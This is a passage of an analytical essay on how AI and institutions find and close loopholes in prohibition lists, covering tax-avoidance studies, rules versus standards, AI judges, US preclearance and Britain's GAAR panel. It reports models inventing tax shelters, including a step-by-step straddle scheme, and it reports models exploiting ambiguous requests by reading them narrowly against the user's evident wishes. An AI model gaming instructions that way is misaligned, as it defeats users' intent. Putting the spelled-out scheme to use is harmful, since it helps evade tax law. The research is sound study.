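Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme asked language models for loopholes more directly in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). They collected 36 American tax strategies, mostly from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. Each took a tax expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and check.

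In the hardest test, a model received the relevant laws, the client's situation and the goal, and had to invent a complete strategy. An expert gave the top mark to 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which were among the strongest models available in 2024. Newer models, including OpenAI's o3, took easier tests, such as filling in one missing step of a known strategy. The best of them supplied essentially the right step a little more than half the time.

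One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new. It used a straddle, a pair of investments in which one side gains roughly what the other loses:

1. The taxpayer owns most of a common trust fund, say 90%, and other people own the rest.
2. The fund buys a straddle, and one side loses $10 million while the other gains $10 million.
3. The fund sells the losing side, and the taxpayer reports 90% of the loss, or $9 million.
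4. The other owners put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to, say, 10%.
5. The fund sells the winning side in the same tax year, and the taxpayer reports only $1 million of the gain.

The taxpayer has a net tax loss of $8 million, although the straddle broke even. Congress had restricted this kind of loss, but selling both sides in one year avoids the restriction.

The expert judged that the strategy worked under the laws the model had been given. But in a later article, the researchers called it "probably a loser in court", according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026). The same was true of many tax shelters that people designed.

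The models were worse at recognising bad strategies. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could no longer work, then asked the models whether it was at least viable. A good expert would have rejected all of them, but o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. When the models graded complete strategies written by other models, their marks also agreed poorly with the expert's. An institution that used such models to screen proposals would need people to check the results.

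### Searching a formal model of the law

A conventional program can also do the searching while a language model translates rules. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) built a simulation of a multinational company and translated a small set of tax and company laws into formal rules. Users could describe further rules in ordinary language for a language model to translate. A separate program then tried many ways of setting up subsidiaries and licensing a patent between them.

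The researchers looked for large differences in profit between plans for the same business in the same countries. Such plans should incur roughly the same tax, so a much higher profit suggests a loophole. The most profitable plans relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch law.

The program rediscovered the main elements of the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, a scheme that multinational companies used for about 20 years. In the simulation, a company could charge 90% of another's revenue for use of a patent. If a German subsidiary earned $300 million, it could pay $270 million to a Dutch company, which could then pay $243 million to an Irish company managed from Bermuda.

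Another program learned rules for recognising the most profitable plans. It classified 98.1% of all plans correctly, but because most plans were ordinary, this figure overstates how well it recognised the most profitable ones. About five in six of the plans it flagged were among the most profitable, and its F1 score of 0.743, which combines precision and recall, implies that it missed about a third of the most profitable plans.

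A formal model lets people see exactly which laws a plan uses. But the search can find loopholes only in laws that somebody has translated, and the language models did not translate them reliably enough. The researchers also knew the scheme in advance, which must have helped them choose the right laws.

### Understanding a request and reading it narrowly

A model can find a loophole by mistake because it misunderstands what people want. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested this by giving 14 models goals that conflicted with a user's ambiguous request.

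In the first experiment, a model had to keep as many objects as possible but also do what the user asked. The user asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials (about 66%), and generally did so even when it had 10,000. Yet when the researchers asked how many the user probably wanted, it correctly answered more than one.

The second experiment used sentences with two possible structures. Suppose a client pays 30% tax if the client "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and 10% otherwise. An unmarried client in New York who has donated to charity pays 30% if the donation is enough by itself, but 10% if the client must also live in Texas. The researchers also swapped the two rates, so a model that always read the sentence the same way would gain nothing on average.

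Several of the stronger models tended to choose whichever reading suited them, but even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did so most often, was far from consistent. The tax version is hard to interpret because many models treated lower tax payments as what the government would prefer. A similar card game avoided this problem and produced roughly the same ranking of the leading commercial models.

In the third experiment, the models chose what to do in 36 short stories, such as one in which someone asks a worker to put "some paper" in a printer. The models that had exploited the word "some" most often also tended to choose the loophole in these stories. Their choices did not consistently depend on whether the request came from a boss, an equal or a subordinate, although people's choices do.

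Given these results, teaching a system the purpose behind its patches, as Armstrong hoped to do, looks less promising as a complete solution. Llama understood the request but still read it narrowly because its instructions rewarded doing so.

### Planners against auditors

In *Detecting tax evasion*, Rosen, Warner and colleagues (2016) simulated tax schemes and audit policies evolving in response to each other, so that a tax agency could anticipate the next scheme before changing its rules.

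Bhattacharya (2025), in *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, used language models as both planner and auditor. The planner was set up to reduce both tax and suspicion, while the auditor wrote patterns for detecting avoidance. The test case was iBOB, a known scheme that, like Son of BOSS, artificially inflates an asset's basis. The planner repeatedly found the scheme, along with variants more effective than those already known. The auditor's patterns became more precise, but neither model gained a lasting advantage, and the simulation alternated between avoidance and enforcement.

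The defender can do more in this setting than in the 100 rounds of patches, because an auditor can look for signs of a scheme across many transactions, while a patch only forbids an exploit that has been described. But the oscillation suggests that even an auditor that keeps learning is unlikely to stop such schemes for good.

### Testing a list before adopting it

An institution could use the same ability to test a list of prohibitions before it takes effect. Officials would give a model the metric and the draft list, ask for policies that raise the metric, and check whether any of the permitted policies would harm a protected interest. In the mountain valley example, they would want the model to propose withdrawing services before a mining company did.

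People have begun to try this with real bills. The GDELT Project's *Legislative Experiments With Gemini* describes asking Google's Gemini Deep Research to look for loopholes in a 2026 US bill on sanctions against Russia.

In an earlier test, described in *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers made small changes to existing laws that looked harmless but broke something important. One change narrowed a few definitions so that conduct the law was supposed to ban became legal. Six models then reviewed the altered laws. The best, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the planted flaw only 10% of the time, and the margin of error was larger than the score.

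That is much lower than the 61% in the simulated regulations, but the tasks were very different. The reviewers had to identify one particular flaw, while the trained model could write 60 plans and get credit for matching any of several patches. The model also got feedback, through its simulated score, on which plans were working.

Both studies used weaker models than those now available. On Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 79% for analysing a client's situation and 88% for calculations. That benchmark measures general tax work, not how well a model finds loopholes, but low scores from 2025 are probably a poor guide to what a well-funded proposer could do now.

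Even simple tests can be useful. In the simulated regulations, asking a language model for 60 plans at once found most of the loopholes that training found. Officials should repeat the test after each round of patches, because patches can create new loopholes, as the Traveller tournament's new rules did.

Interpreting the results would take more work because a new list has no reference answers. Someone would have to judge whether each plan defeated a prohibition's purpose, and the models' record of judging their own strategies suggests that a person should do this rather than a model.

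A successful test also produces evasive proposals that others could use. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 tax strategies but gave all of them to researchers at the American tax agency. Officials could similarly keep their findings secret until they had amended the list. But if they left a loophole open because closing it would block too many useful policies, a proposer with a similar model might still find it.

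## Rules or standards for the prohibited list

How often officials have to amend a list of prohibitions depends partly on whether they write it as rules or standards. Legislators settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts. A court settles much of the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, when it judges a case. A futarchy could use a rule, such as "no policy may order residents to leave their homes", or a standard, such as "no policy may unreasonably deprive people of security in their homes".

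In his economic analysis *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that the choice between a rule and a standard is separate from how detailed the law is. A rule can take up one line or a hundred pages, and a judge applying a standard may have to weigh one factor or twenty. Adding banned policies to a list therefore doesn't turn it into a standard.

### When a rule pays for itself

Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because legislators have to decide the answers in advance. But rules are usually easier to use, because under a standard people have to guess how a court would judge their plans, and the court then has to work out the answer. Rules are therefore better for situations that come up often.

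Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $20,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after

($1,000,000 − $100,000) / ($20,000 − $1,000) ≈ 47 cases.

Evasion raises the number of cases needed before the rule becomes cheaper than the standard. If 1% of proposals are evasive and each does $1 million of harm unless stopped, evasion adds an average of $10,000 a case to the cost of the rule. If a court applying the standard would stop four fifths of the evasive proposals, evasion adds only $2,000 a case to the cost of the standard, and the rule becomes cheaper after 82 cases. If 2% of proposals are evasive, the rule becomes cheaper after 300 cases, and above about 2.4% it never does.

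But courts also make mistakes. If a court applying the standard wrongly rejects a useful proposal worth $500,000 once in every 50 cases, the standard costs another $10,000 per case on average. If 1% of proposals are evasive, the rule then becomes cheaper after only 43 proposals. Legislators would have to guess most of these figures before the list came into use.

Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires. This is normally an advantage of rules, but it also helps a proposer who wants to know exactly what the list leaves out.

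### Making a rare policy common

The calculation so far treats the share of evasive proposals as fixed. *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), by the tax scholar David Weisbach, argues that the rule itself can change that share. To keep a rule short, drafters concentrate on common transactions and accept some wrong results for rare ones. This is often sensible, but taxpayers can choose the form of their transactions, so they will make a rare transaction common if the rule taxes it too lightly. Legislators then have to add detail to cover a transaction almost nobody used to make, and the new detail will tax other rare transactions incorrectly.

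Weisbach saw anti-avoidance standards as a way to limit the complexity of tax law. Courts can apply a standard to rare transactions if they arise, so the rules for common ones can stay simple.

The same problem could easily mislead someone drafting a prohibited list into assuming that a harmful policy will stay as rare as it was before the list existed. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 empties a village by withdrawing services, and each such proposal does $1 million of harm. Over 100 proposals the expected harm is $100,000, so a clause that costs $200,000 to write seems too expensive. But if proposers notice the omission and the share rises to 5%, the expected harm is $5 million.

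### Keeping proposers uncertain

A standard may also discourage evasion because proposers can't be sure what it covers. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a related case in which an employer keeps workers uncertain about how it will reward them.

In a model by Ederer and colleagues, a worker divides effort between two tasks. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second, and the employer can't tell which type a worker is. The employer wants a balance of both tasks, but if it announces a fixed rate of pay for each, the worker can game the scheme by concentrating on the easier one. They prove that, with fixed rates, the employer can't get both types of worker to do some of each task, even by offering a choice of contracts.

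The employer can do better by choosing at random between two pay schemes, without telling the worker which one applies. Suppose a worker has ten hours and produces one unit an hour. If both tasks pay $100 a unit, every split of the hours earns $1,000, so the worker does only the easier task. If instead a coin toss decides which task pays $180 a unit and which pays $20, ten hours on one task earns either $1,800 or $200. Five hours on each earns $1,000 for certain, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to do both.

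The scheme has a cost, because the employer must pay workers more to accept any risk that remains. Fixed rates are better if:

- the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier;
- the worker doesn't mind risk enough to do both tasks;
- the employer doesn't gain enough from a balance between them.

Random rates are better in some other cases, such as when the two tasks are almost equally hard for the worker.

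The result only weakly supports a vague prohibited list, mainly because many proposers would not mind the risk. A company that submits twenty drafts and expects four to pass doesn't much care which four. A standard will still deter it if the court rejects evasive drafts more often than harmless ones, but that depends on the court's accuracy rather than its unpredictability.

Hiding the metric would not help either. If officials chose at random between two definitions of welfare after adopting a policy, traders would price the average of the two scores, so proposers could aim for a high average.

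### Standards that turn into rules

McBarnet and Whelan, who studied creative compliance, doubted that broad legal language stays broad once companies start asking for guidance. In *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued more generally that people who apply rules tend to add exceptions, making the rules more like standards, while people who apply standards tend to develop fixed tests, which make the standards more like rules. For example, a park keeper who enforces a ban on vehicles will probably let in an ambulance, and a court that keeps judging whether drivers were reasonable may settle on a speed that it usually treats as unreasonable.

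A court applying a prohibited list might reject a policy that would drive out 60% of a village, then allow one that would drive out 30%. The next company could aim for 45%. After enough rulings, proposers would know roughly where the limit was and could design policies to fall just within it, as Nvidia did with its chips.

Rules and standards need not become identical, though. A court applying a standard can decide that 45% is too many in a village with nowhere else to go, whereas a bank supervisor applying a one-year rule could not count 364 days as more than a year.

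### Loopholes without bad drafting

Better wording may never remove every loophole. The law professor Leo Katz argued in *Why the Law Is So Perverse* (2011) that many loopholes exist because the law serves several aims at once. He drew on voting theory, which shows that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who controls the order of the votes can then control the result.

Here is how that could happen with a standard. Landslides threaten the road to a village, and the state can keep the road open, close it, or move all the residents to new houses in town. A court considers three aims, and ranks the options like this:

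| Rank | Security at home | Safety | Low public cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Keep the road open | Rehouse everyone | Close the road |
| Middle | Rehouse everyone | Close the road | Keep the road open |
| Worst | Close the road | Keep the road open | Rehouse everyone |

The court allows any change that is better on at least two aims. A company that wants the village empty can't get everyone rehoused directly, because keeping the road open is cheaper and better for security than rehousing. But it can first propose closing the road, which is safer and cheaper than keeping it open. Once the road is closed, rehousing everyone is better for security and safety, so the court allows that too.

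The court could block this plan by comparing the second proposal with the situation before the road closed. It could also give security at home absolute priority, which would prevent such cycles but force the state to keep open even a road that was about to collapse. Katz's argument is a good reason to doubt that any wording will stop every evasive proposal, but it doesn't imply that all wordings are equally easy to evade.

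### Honest proposers and cautious traders

A vague ban is also unfair to people who want to obey it, and it may discourage them more than it discourages a mining company. Under Hanson's original scheme, a proposer pays $100,000 and receives $1 million if the policy passes. A charity with a 15% chance of success would expect to make $50,000. If the court had a 40% chance of rejecting the charity's harmless policy, its chance of success would fall to 9%, and it would expect to lose $10,000. A mining company with the same 9% chance would still expect to make $800,000 if it would gain another $9 million from its policy passing. A more accurate court would reduce this difference, but only if proposers trusted its accuracy.

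Traders also have to consider the court. If it rules before a policy takes effect, the exchange cancels bets on a rejected proposal, so the price reflects only the cases in which the court allows it. This can work quite well. Suppose nobody knows whether families in the mountain valley would leave if the state withdrew their services. If they would leave, the mine could open and add 0.020 to the welfare score, but the court would reject the proposal. If they would stay, the court would allow it and the score would rise by only 0.001. Traders who trust the court to find out which will happen will put the gain at 0.001, well below the 0.01 needed for approval.

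If the court can strike down a policy after it takes effect, traders have to include that risk in the price. Let g be the gain if the policy survives, q the chance that the court strikes it down, and 0.005 the loss from the wasted effort if it does. The expected gain is

(1 − q)g − 0.005q.

A harmless policy with a gain of 0.012 and a 20% chance of rejection has an expected gain of 0.0086, so it fails. One with a gain of 0.030 passes even with a 50% chance of rejection. A vague standard would therefore block many useful policies with modest gains but let some riskier ones through.

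### Whether AI judges could apply a standard

Language models could make standards cheaper to apply. If they cut the cost of a case from $20,000 to $2,000, the rule in the first example would become cheaper than the standard after 900 cases instead of 47. The models might also make decisions more predictable, though the evidence is mixed.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 61 American federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. One state limited the injured passenger's damages to $250,000, while the other allowed the full $750,000. Some judges had to follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people had lived.

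OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard. The judges gave it 52% of the time. With each version of the case weighted equally, their rate was about 77% under the rule and 45% under the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score, but some older models did worse. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people had lived, which was the expected answer every time under the standard but never under the rule.

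Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one correct answer, because the legal materials allowed exceptions. Some judges may have used this freedom to avoid a limit on damages that they thought unjust. If so, GPT-5's perfect score partly reflects a habit of treating a standard as a rule. In the earlier *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal more like law students, who followed precedent, than like professional judges. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) similarly criticizes judges who ask a model what a legal term means, because doing so assumes that there is one correct answer.

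Still, models consider a rule's purpose as well as its words. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave models short stories about rules, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs that was meant to keep out unruly pets. One customer brings a well-trained guide dog, which breaks the words of the rule but not its purpose, and another brings a badly behaved monkey, which obeys the words but defeats the purpose. Across five experiments with 13 models, both words and purpose affected the models' judgments, much as they affected people's. The result held for new stories written after the tested models' training data ended, so memory is unlikely to explain it. An evasive proposal resembles the monkey case, and a judge who considers purpose has a reason to exclude it.

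Judging what is reasonable may be harder. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers were generally close to people's but varied less, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour governments and companies. That would be a serious bias in the valley, where a company wants the mine and the state saves money by withdrawing services. But the models had very little context and were instructed not to reason, so a full hearing might produce different results.

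Models can also be inconsistent on difficult cases. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 questions on which judges had disagreed and asked models each one 20 times in identical words. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. Newer models may well be more consistent, but GPT-5's perfect consistency on one fairly ordinary case doesn't show that they are consistent on difficult ones.

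Even perfect consistency would create a problem, because a company could test its drafts on the same model before submitting one. If the model wrongly allows 1% of evasive drafts, and its mistakes are independent, a company that tests 500 of them has a 99% chance of finding at least one that passes. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) similarly warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle, and easier for AI agents to manipulate. The court could keep its model private, which would make decisions harder to predict, or have people review the proposals the model allows, which would cost more.

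### One prohibition in five forms

Legislators can also combine rules and standards. Below are five ways to write the ban on eviction, and what would probably happen under each to the valley proposal, which ends services, including water, in small settlements above a certain altitude:

| Form | Wording | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | No policy may order residents to leave their homes without their consent. | Allowed, because nobody orders them to leave |
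| Standard | No policy may unreasonably deprive people of security in their homes. | Uncertain, because the company can argue that the mine's benefits make the cuts reasonable |
| Rule with a purpose clause | The rule above, plus: A court must also reject any policy that would make residents leave against their will in much the same way. | Blocked, if the court accepts that most households would have to leave |
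| General ban with examples | No policy may force residents from their homes without their consent, for example by demolishing houses or cutting off water. | Blocked, because it cuts off water |
| Standard with a safe harbour | The standard above, plus: A policy is allowed if it sets the same conditions for every settlement. | Allowed, because the limits on size and altitude apply everywhere |

A safe harbour describes conduct that the law will definitely allow. The company can satisfy the one in the table by choosing conditions that fit the valley, even though it sounds fair. A safer version would describe a harmless result, such as every household keeping an equivalent service in the same place. Proposers would still know that they could replace a village school with a free bus to a nearby one.

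The examples stop the original proposal, but the company could revise it to leave the water on and still close the road and the school. A court might then decide the examples cover only direct interference with a house or its utilities. Legislators could reduce this risk by choosing more varied examples and adding examples of policies they want to allow. The purpose clause doesn't depend on which services the company cuts, so it would probably block the revised version too.

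The rule also blocks some policies it shouldn't, such as evacuating a village before a flood. Legislators could let proposers use the purpose clause to excuse a policy that breaks the rule, but a mining company would then argue that its evictions were harmless too. American tax law usually avoids this problem by letting the government, but not the taxpayer, argue that a transaction's substance differs from its form. The prohibited list could work the same way, with a separate written exception for emergencies.

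On the earlier figures, the purpose clause is worth its cost. Suppose it adds $100,000 to the cost of writing the rule, and the court needs it in one case in ten, at $20,000 each. Applying the law then costs an average of $3,000 a case. If the clause also stops four fifths of the harm from evasion, and 1% of proposals are evasive, the remaining harm adds $2,000, for a total of $5,000 a case. The total is $11,000 for the rule alone and $22,000 for the standard. The clause pays for itself after 17 cases, and the rule with the clause becomes cheaper than the standard after 59.

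These savings depend on someone noticing which cases need the clause. A clerk can check whether a proposal orders anyone to leave, but may have no reason to suspect that a change in road maintenance will lead everyone in a valley to move away.

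## Procedures for challenging evasive proposals

A purpose clause is useful only if someone notices that a proposal defeats the purpose, such as a change in road maintenance that will empty a valley of its residents, and can challenge it in court in time. The United States and Britain have both tried large-scale procedures for detecting and challenging evasive proposals. From 1965 to 2013, some American states and counties needed federal approval before changing any voting rule. In Britain, sellers of tax schemes have had to report them since 2004, and a panel of experts set up in 2013 gives opinions on schemes that the tax authority considers abusive.

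### Preclearance

Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act created the American requirement, called preclearance. Preclearance first applied to places that had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted. These included six southern states, Alaska and some counties elsewhere. Congress later added Texas, Arizona and parts of several other states.

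According to the Department of Justice's *About Section 5 Of The Voting Rights Act*, places covered by Section 5 had to submit every voting change and prove that it had no discriminatory purpose or effect. They could ask a court in Washington for approval, but more than 99% of changes went to the department, a cheaper route. If the department did not object within 60 days, the change could take effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Processing of Submissions*, the 60 days could restart when the place sent more information. Private citizens could sue a place that failed to submit a change, but they could not appeal the department's decision to allow one.

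Officials submitted 556,268 changes in all, according to the Department of Justice's *Section 5 Changes By Type And Year*. The department objected to about 1% of them, and to a far smaller share towards the end. Election-law scholars Pildes and Tokaji count 76 objections to 208,047 changes from 2000 to 2012, or about one in 2,700.

The review stopped or altered more proposals than the department refused. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2013), dissenting in *Shelby County v. Holder*, noted that from 1982 to 2006 the department blocked more than 700 changes, while officials altered or withdrew more than 800 others. In 2001, the all-white board of Kilmichael, Mississippi, cancelled the town's election after an unprecedented number of Black candidates had entered. The department made the town hold the election, and voters chose their first Black mayor.

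Of the 76 objections that Pildes and Tokaji count, 39 were to new district maps and 20 to new methods of election, such as electing a whole council city-wide. Only one concerned a polling place or early-voting site, although officials submitted nearly 38,000 changes of that kind. Most of those changes were presumably harmless. But closing one polling station rarely does enough harm to stand out, and with at least 14,000 changes to review each year, the department could have missed harm that built up over many closures.

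### After Shelby County

In *Shelby County*, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Congress could no longer use its old formula to decide which places needed approval. The ruling ended preclearance except where a court orders it for a particular place. Within a day, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter-identification law that preclearance had blocked.

In the University at Buffalo's *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (2025), Kevin Morris and Michael Miller compare counties formerly subject to preclearance with similar counties that were not. The gap between white and nonwhite turnout grew in both groups from 2012 to 2022, but about twice as fast in the first. WUFT (2024) reports increases of 9 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second. If nothing else affected the two groups differently, the end of preclearance would account for about 4 points of the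 increase.

The harm appears real, but its size is uncertain. In *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout*, Billings, Braun and colleagues (2022) estimate a smaller effect, with Black turnout falling by about one percentage point relative to white turnout. They studied elections up to 2018 using a 2020 voter list, which left out anyone officials had already removed from the rolls. They also cite earlier studies that found no fall, perhaps because the new restrictions prompted more people to vote.

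The department almost never refused to let a polling place move, so its refusals can't have protected many voters. A loss of turnout is therefore hard to explain unless preclearance worked mainly by deterrence. Officials may have softened changes they expected the department to refuse, or not proposed them at all. Pildes and Tokaji accept that this is possible, but they think nobody can know how large the effect was.

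Voters can still sue, but only after a change takes effect. Levitt (2013) points out that a court would dismiss a suit against an unsigned bill. By the time voters have gathered their evidence, officials may have won several elections under the new rules. Even preclearance didn't always stop officials from using new rules. In 2008 Calera, a city in Shelby County, asked for approval of a map without its only majority-Black district. The Justice Department objected, but the city held the election anyway, and the district's Black councilman lost his seat. The department had to go to court to get the district restored.

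### Britain's register of tax schemes

Britain requires the promoter of a tax scheme to report it to the tax authority, HMRC, if the scheme is expected to produce a tax advantage, the advantage is one of its main benefits, and the scheme has at least one listed warning sign, or hallmark. One hallmark is that the promoter would want to keep the scheme secret from HMRC or from competitors. Another is that the promoter could charge a premium fee for it. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which clients must put on their tax returns.

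Several hallmarks concern how promoters sell a scheme, so they can apply even if promoters don't admit that it defeats the law's purpose. A futarchy could similarly require a closer look at any proposal whose author has a large private stake in it, or whose conditions fit only one valley.

Promoters disclosed 2,289 schemes in the first eight years, according to the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012). The auditors thought disclosure had helped HMRC close gaps in the law, but found little evidence that it was stopping the sale of highly contrived schemes. HMRC won 86% of its avoidance cases in court in 2011–12, yet promoters still disclosed more than 100 new schemes a year.

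HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes* acknowledges that many promoters and users of a common kind of tax avoidance scheme, which disguises wages as something else, did not fully disclose it. Promoters face penalties of up to £600 a day, which a tribunal can raise to £1 million or more. But TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) found no sign that anyone had prosecuted a promoter in the previous five years, and said HMRC was unlikely to collect one £1 million penalty. The government has since proposed making failure to disclose a crime.

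### The Advisory Panel

Before HMRC can use Britain's general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) against a scheme, it must normally have an opinion from the GAAR Advisory Panel on that scheme or an equivalent one. Three panel members read written arguments from both sides and decide whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action. Drysdale explains in *Dirty dozen* that this is a simpler question than the double reasonableness test a court applies. The opinion isn't binding, but a court must take it into account.

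One opinion can affect many taxpayers. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) reports 19 published opinions and more than 3,700 HMRC notices applying the panel's views to people who had used the schemes.

The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 30 January 2026* (2026) concerned a man who owned nearly all of an investment company. A few days before he died in 2014, he put his shares into a trust for the company's employees, because gifts to such trusts can be exempt from inheritance tax. He was the only employee. Three of his grandchildren became employees after his death, and later dividends went to relatives who held shares outside the trust. The panel left the technical arguments about the exemption to the courts. It read parliamentary debates from the 1970s, concluded that Parliament had not wanted families to use employee trusts this way,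 and unanimously found the arrangement unreasonable. The panel gave its opinion seven months after HMRC referred the case and more than 11 years after the man's death.

Taxpayers rarely win before the GAAR Advisory Panel. BKL's *Participator loans* (2022) describes the panel's first opinion in a taxpayer's favour, which came after nearly two dozen referrals. A shareholder had repaid a loan from one company by borrowing from another in the same group. The panel saw nothing contrived in this, and thought the gap in the law was too "big and obvious" for a general anti-abuse rule to fill. The panel found against another scheme in July (GAAR Advisory Panel, 2026).

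When the first members took office, Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) predicted that one sympathetic member could in effect veto a case, because HMRC would be unlikely to proceed without unanimous support. That fear now looks misplaced. The panel's record might instead suggest that it favours HMRC, whose commissioners appoint its members, though HMRC also chooses which cases to refer and has every reason to pick strong ones. Tax Adviser complains that at least 80% of the opinions concern contrived ways of paying people, which gives other taxpayers little guidance.

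### Choices for a metric-driven institution

The two procedures differ in almost every respect:

| | Preclearance | British panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who objects | Justice Department | HMRC |
| When | Before the change takes effect | After someone has used the scheme |
| Who must prove the case | The state or county | HMRC |
| Who decides | The department or a court in Washington | A court, after the panel's advice |
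| Time limit | 60 days, then automatic approval | Usually 60 days for an opinion |

A futarchy needs to hear challenges before adoption, because a court can't bring back a destroyed village. Letting anyone bring a challenge would also help. In both procedures, the main power to object belonged to one government body, which might lose interest or change its politics. The villagers would probably notice the danger before any official did. Under the Byrd rule, any US senator may object.

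Putting the burden of proof on the proposer makes sense for facts that only the proposer knows, such as whether the mine could open with people still living in the valley. But making hundreds of harmless proposers prove a negative would be wasteful. As a compromise, the challenger could first have to show a serious reason for doubt, which the proposer would then have to answer. American employment law does something similar once a worker has shown a disparity.

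### Paying challengers

Hanson's veto market rewards people for spotting harm, but only harm that traders expect representatives to add to the metric. Challengers would need another source of money. In an invented scheme, a challenge costs $50,000 to prepare, a successful challenger receives $400,000, and an unsuccessful one loses a bond of $100,000. With a probability p of success, the expected profit is

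$400,000p − $100,000(1 − p) − $50,000 = $500,000p − $150,000,

which is positive when p is above 30%. Without the bond, a 12.5% chance would be enough, and the court would hear many more weak cases. The villagers would still have to find $150,000 before the hearing, so they might need a public fund or a lawyer willing to work for a share of the reward.

Challengers must also identify which proposals are evasive. In a second invented example, 20 of 1,000 proposals are evasive. Reviewers catch 80% of those, or 16, and wrongly flag 5% of the other 980, or 49. Although the reviewers are fairly accurate, only about a quarter of the 65 flagged proposals are evasive. Blocking every flagged proposal would stop about three harmless policies for each evasive one.

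A second, more careful review would help. If a court upheld 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, it would block about 14 evasive proposals and 5 harmless ones. Preclearance worked in much the same way. The department asked for more information about roughly 3.5% of changes and refused far fewer.

Under the numbers in the two invented examples, someone who challenged flagged proposals at random would lose money on average. Even if the court were perfectly accurate, each challenge would have a 25% chance of winning, below the 30% needed to make a profit. The institution could raise the reward to about $510,000, or pay people to investigate flagged proposals before they decide whether to challenge.

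### Delay, settlement and capture

Some people would challenge a proposal without expecting to win. If each day's delay cost a mining company $20,000, a rival could spend $150,000 on a hopeless case and cost the company $1.2 million over 60 days. The court could discourage this by hearing all the objections together and giving the company the losing challenger's bond. A firm deadline also limits delay, but if proposals are approved whenever reviewers miss the deadline, as they were under preclearance, a company could submit so many drafts that reviewers ran out of time.

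Paying challengers also gives proposers someone to buy off. Suppose a challenger has already spent the $50,000 and has an even chance of winning. Continuing is worth $150,000 to the challenger. The company stands to make $10 million if its proposal passes, so the challenge costs it $5 million in expectation. Any payment between $150,000 and $5 million would make both better off, provided the challenger could withdraw and recover the bond. The villagers would get nothing. The court should therefore be able to continue a case after the challenger drops out, or let someone else take it over.

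Whoever decides a challenge may also have an interest in the outcome. MetaDAO's keyholders, for example, could cancel proposals that affected the company directing them. Under preclearance, nobody could appeal against an approval, so a friendly administration could decline to object. Letting affected people appeal would make that harder, and having different bodies appoint the judges would also help.

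Proposers can also learn from each refusal. In 1993 the city of Millen, Georgia, proposed delaying an election in a majority-Black district by two years. After the Justice Department refused to approve the delay, the county tried to move a polling place from a mostly Black neighbourhood to an inaccessible site outside the city limits. Publishing the reasons for a refusal helps honest proposers comply, but it also shows others what to change. A court could require companies to disclose any earlier refusals they received and compare a revised draft with the one it replaces. It would then have to watch for drafts submitted through a new subsidiary.

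### Who gains more from AI

AI could help legislators write better prohibitions, but it could also help companies get around them, and it isn't obvious who would gain more. Legislators have the advantage of deciding who may propose a policy, what the proposer must disclose and who hears a challenge. They can also test a draft list of prohibitions for months before anyone else sees it, and a large government can outspend most companies. The experiments with simulated regulations give some support to this view, since even a simple search exposed many loopholes in advance, and the loopholes found after many patches usually earned much less.

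Companies can adopt a new model in days, while a legislature may take months to amend a law. Companies can also study a published list of prohibitions in private, and they need to find only one gap. Cheap legal search also threatens laws that have survived mainly because hiring lawyers to get around them cost too much. In the simulations, patches never stopped new loopholes from appearing. In the tax tests, models often failed to reject schemes that could not work, a serious weakness in a reviewer. Even without much help from AI, Nvidia took less than a month to announce a chip that complied with the first export limits, and the government took about a year to change them.

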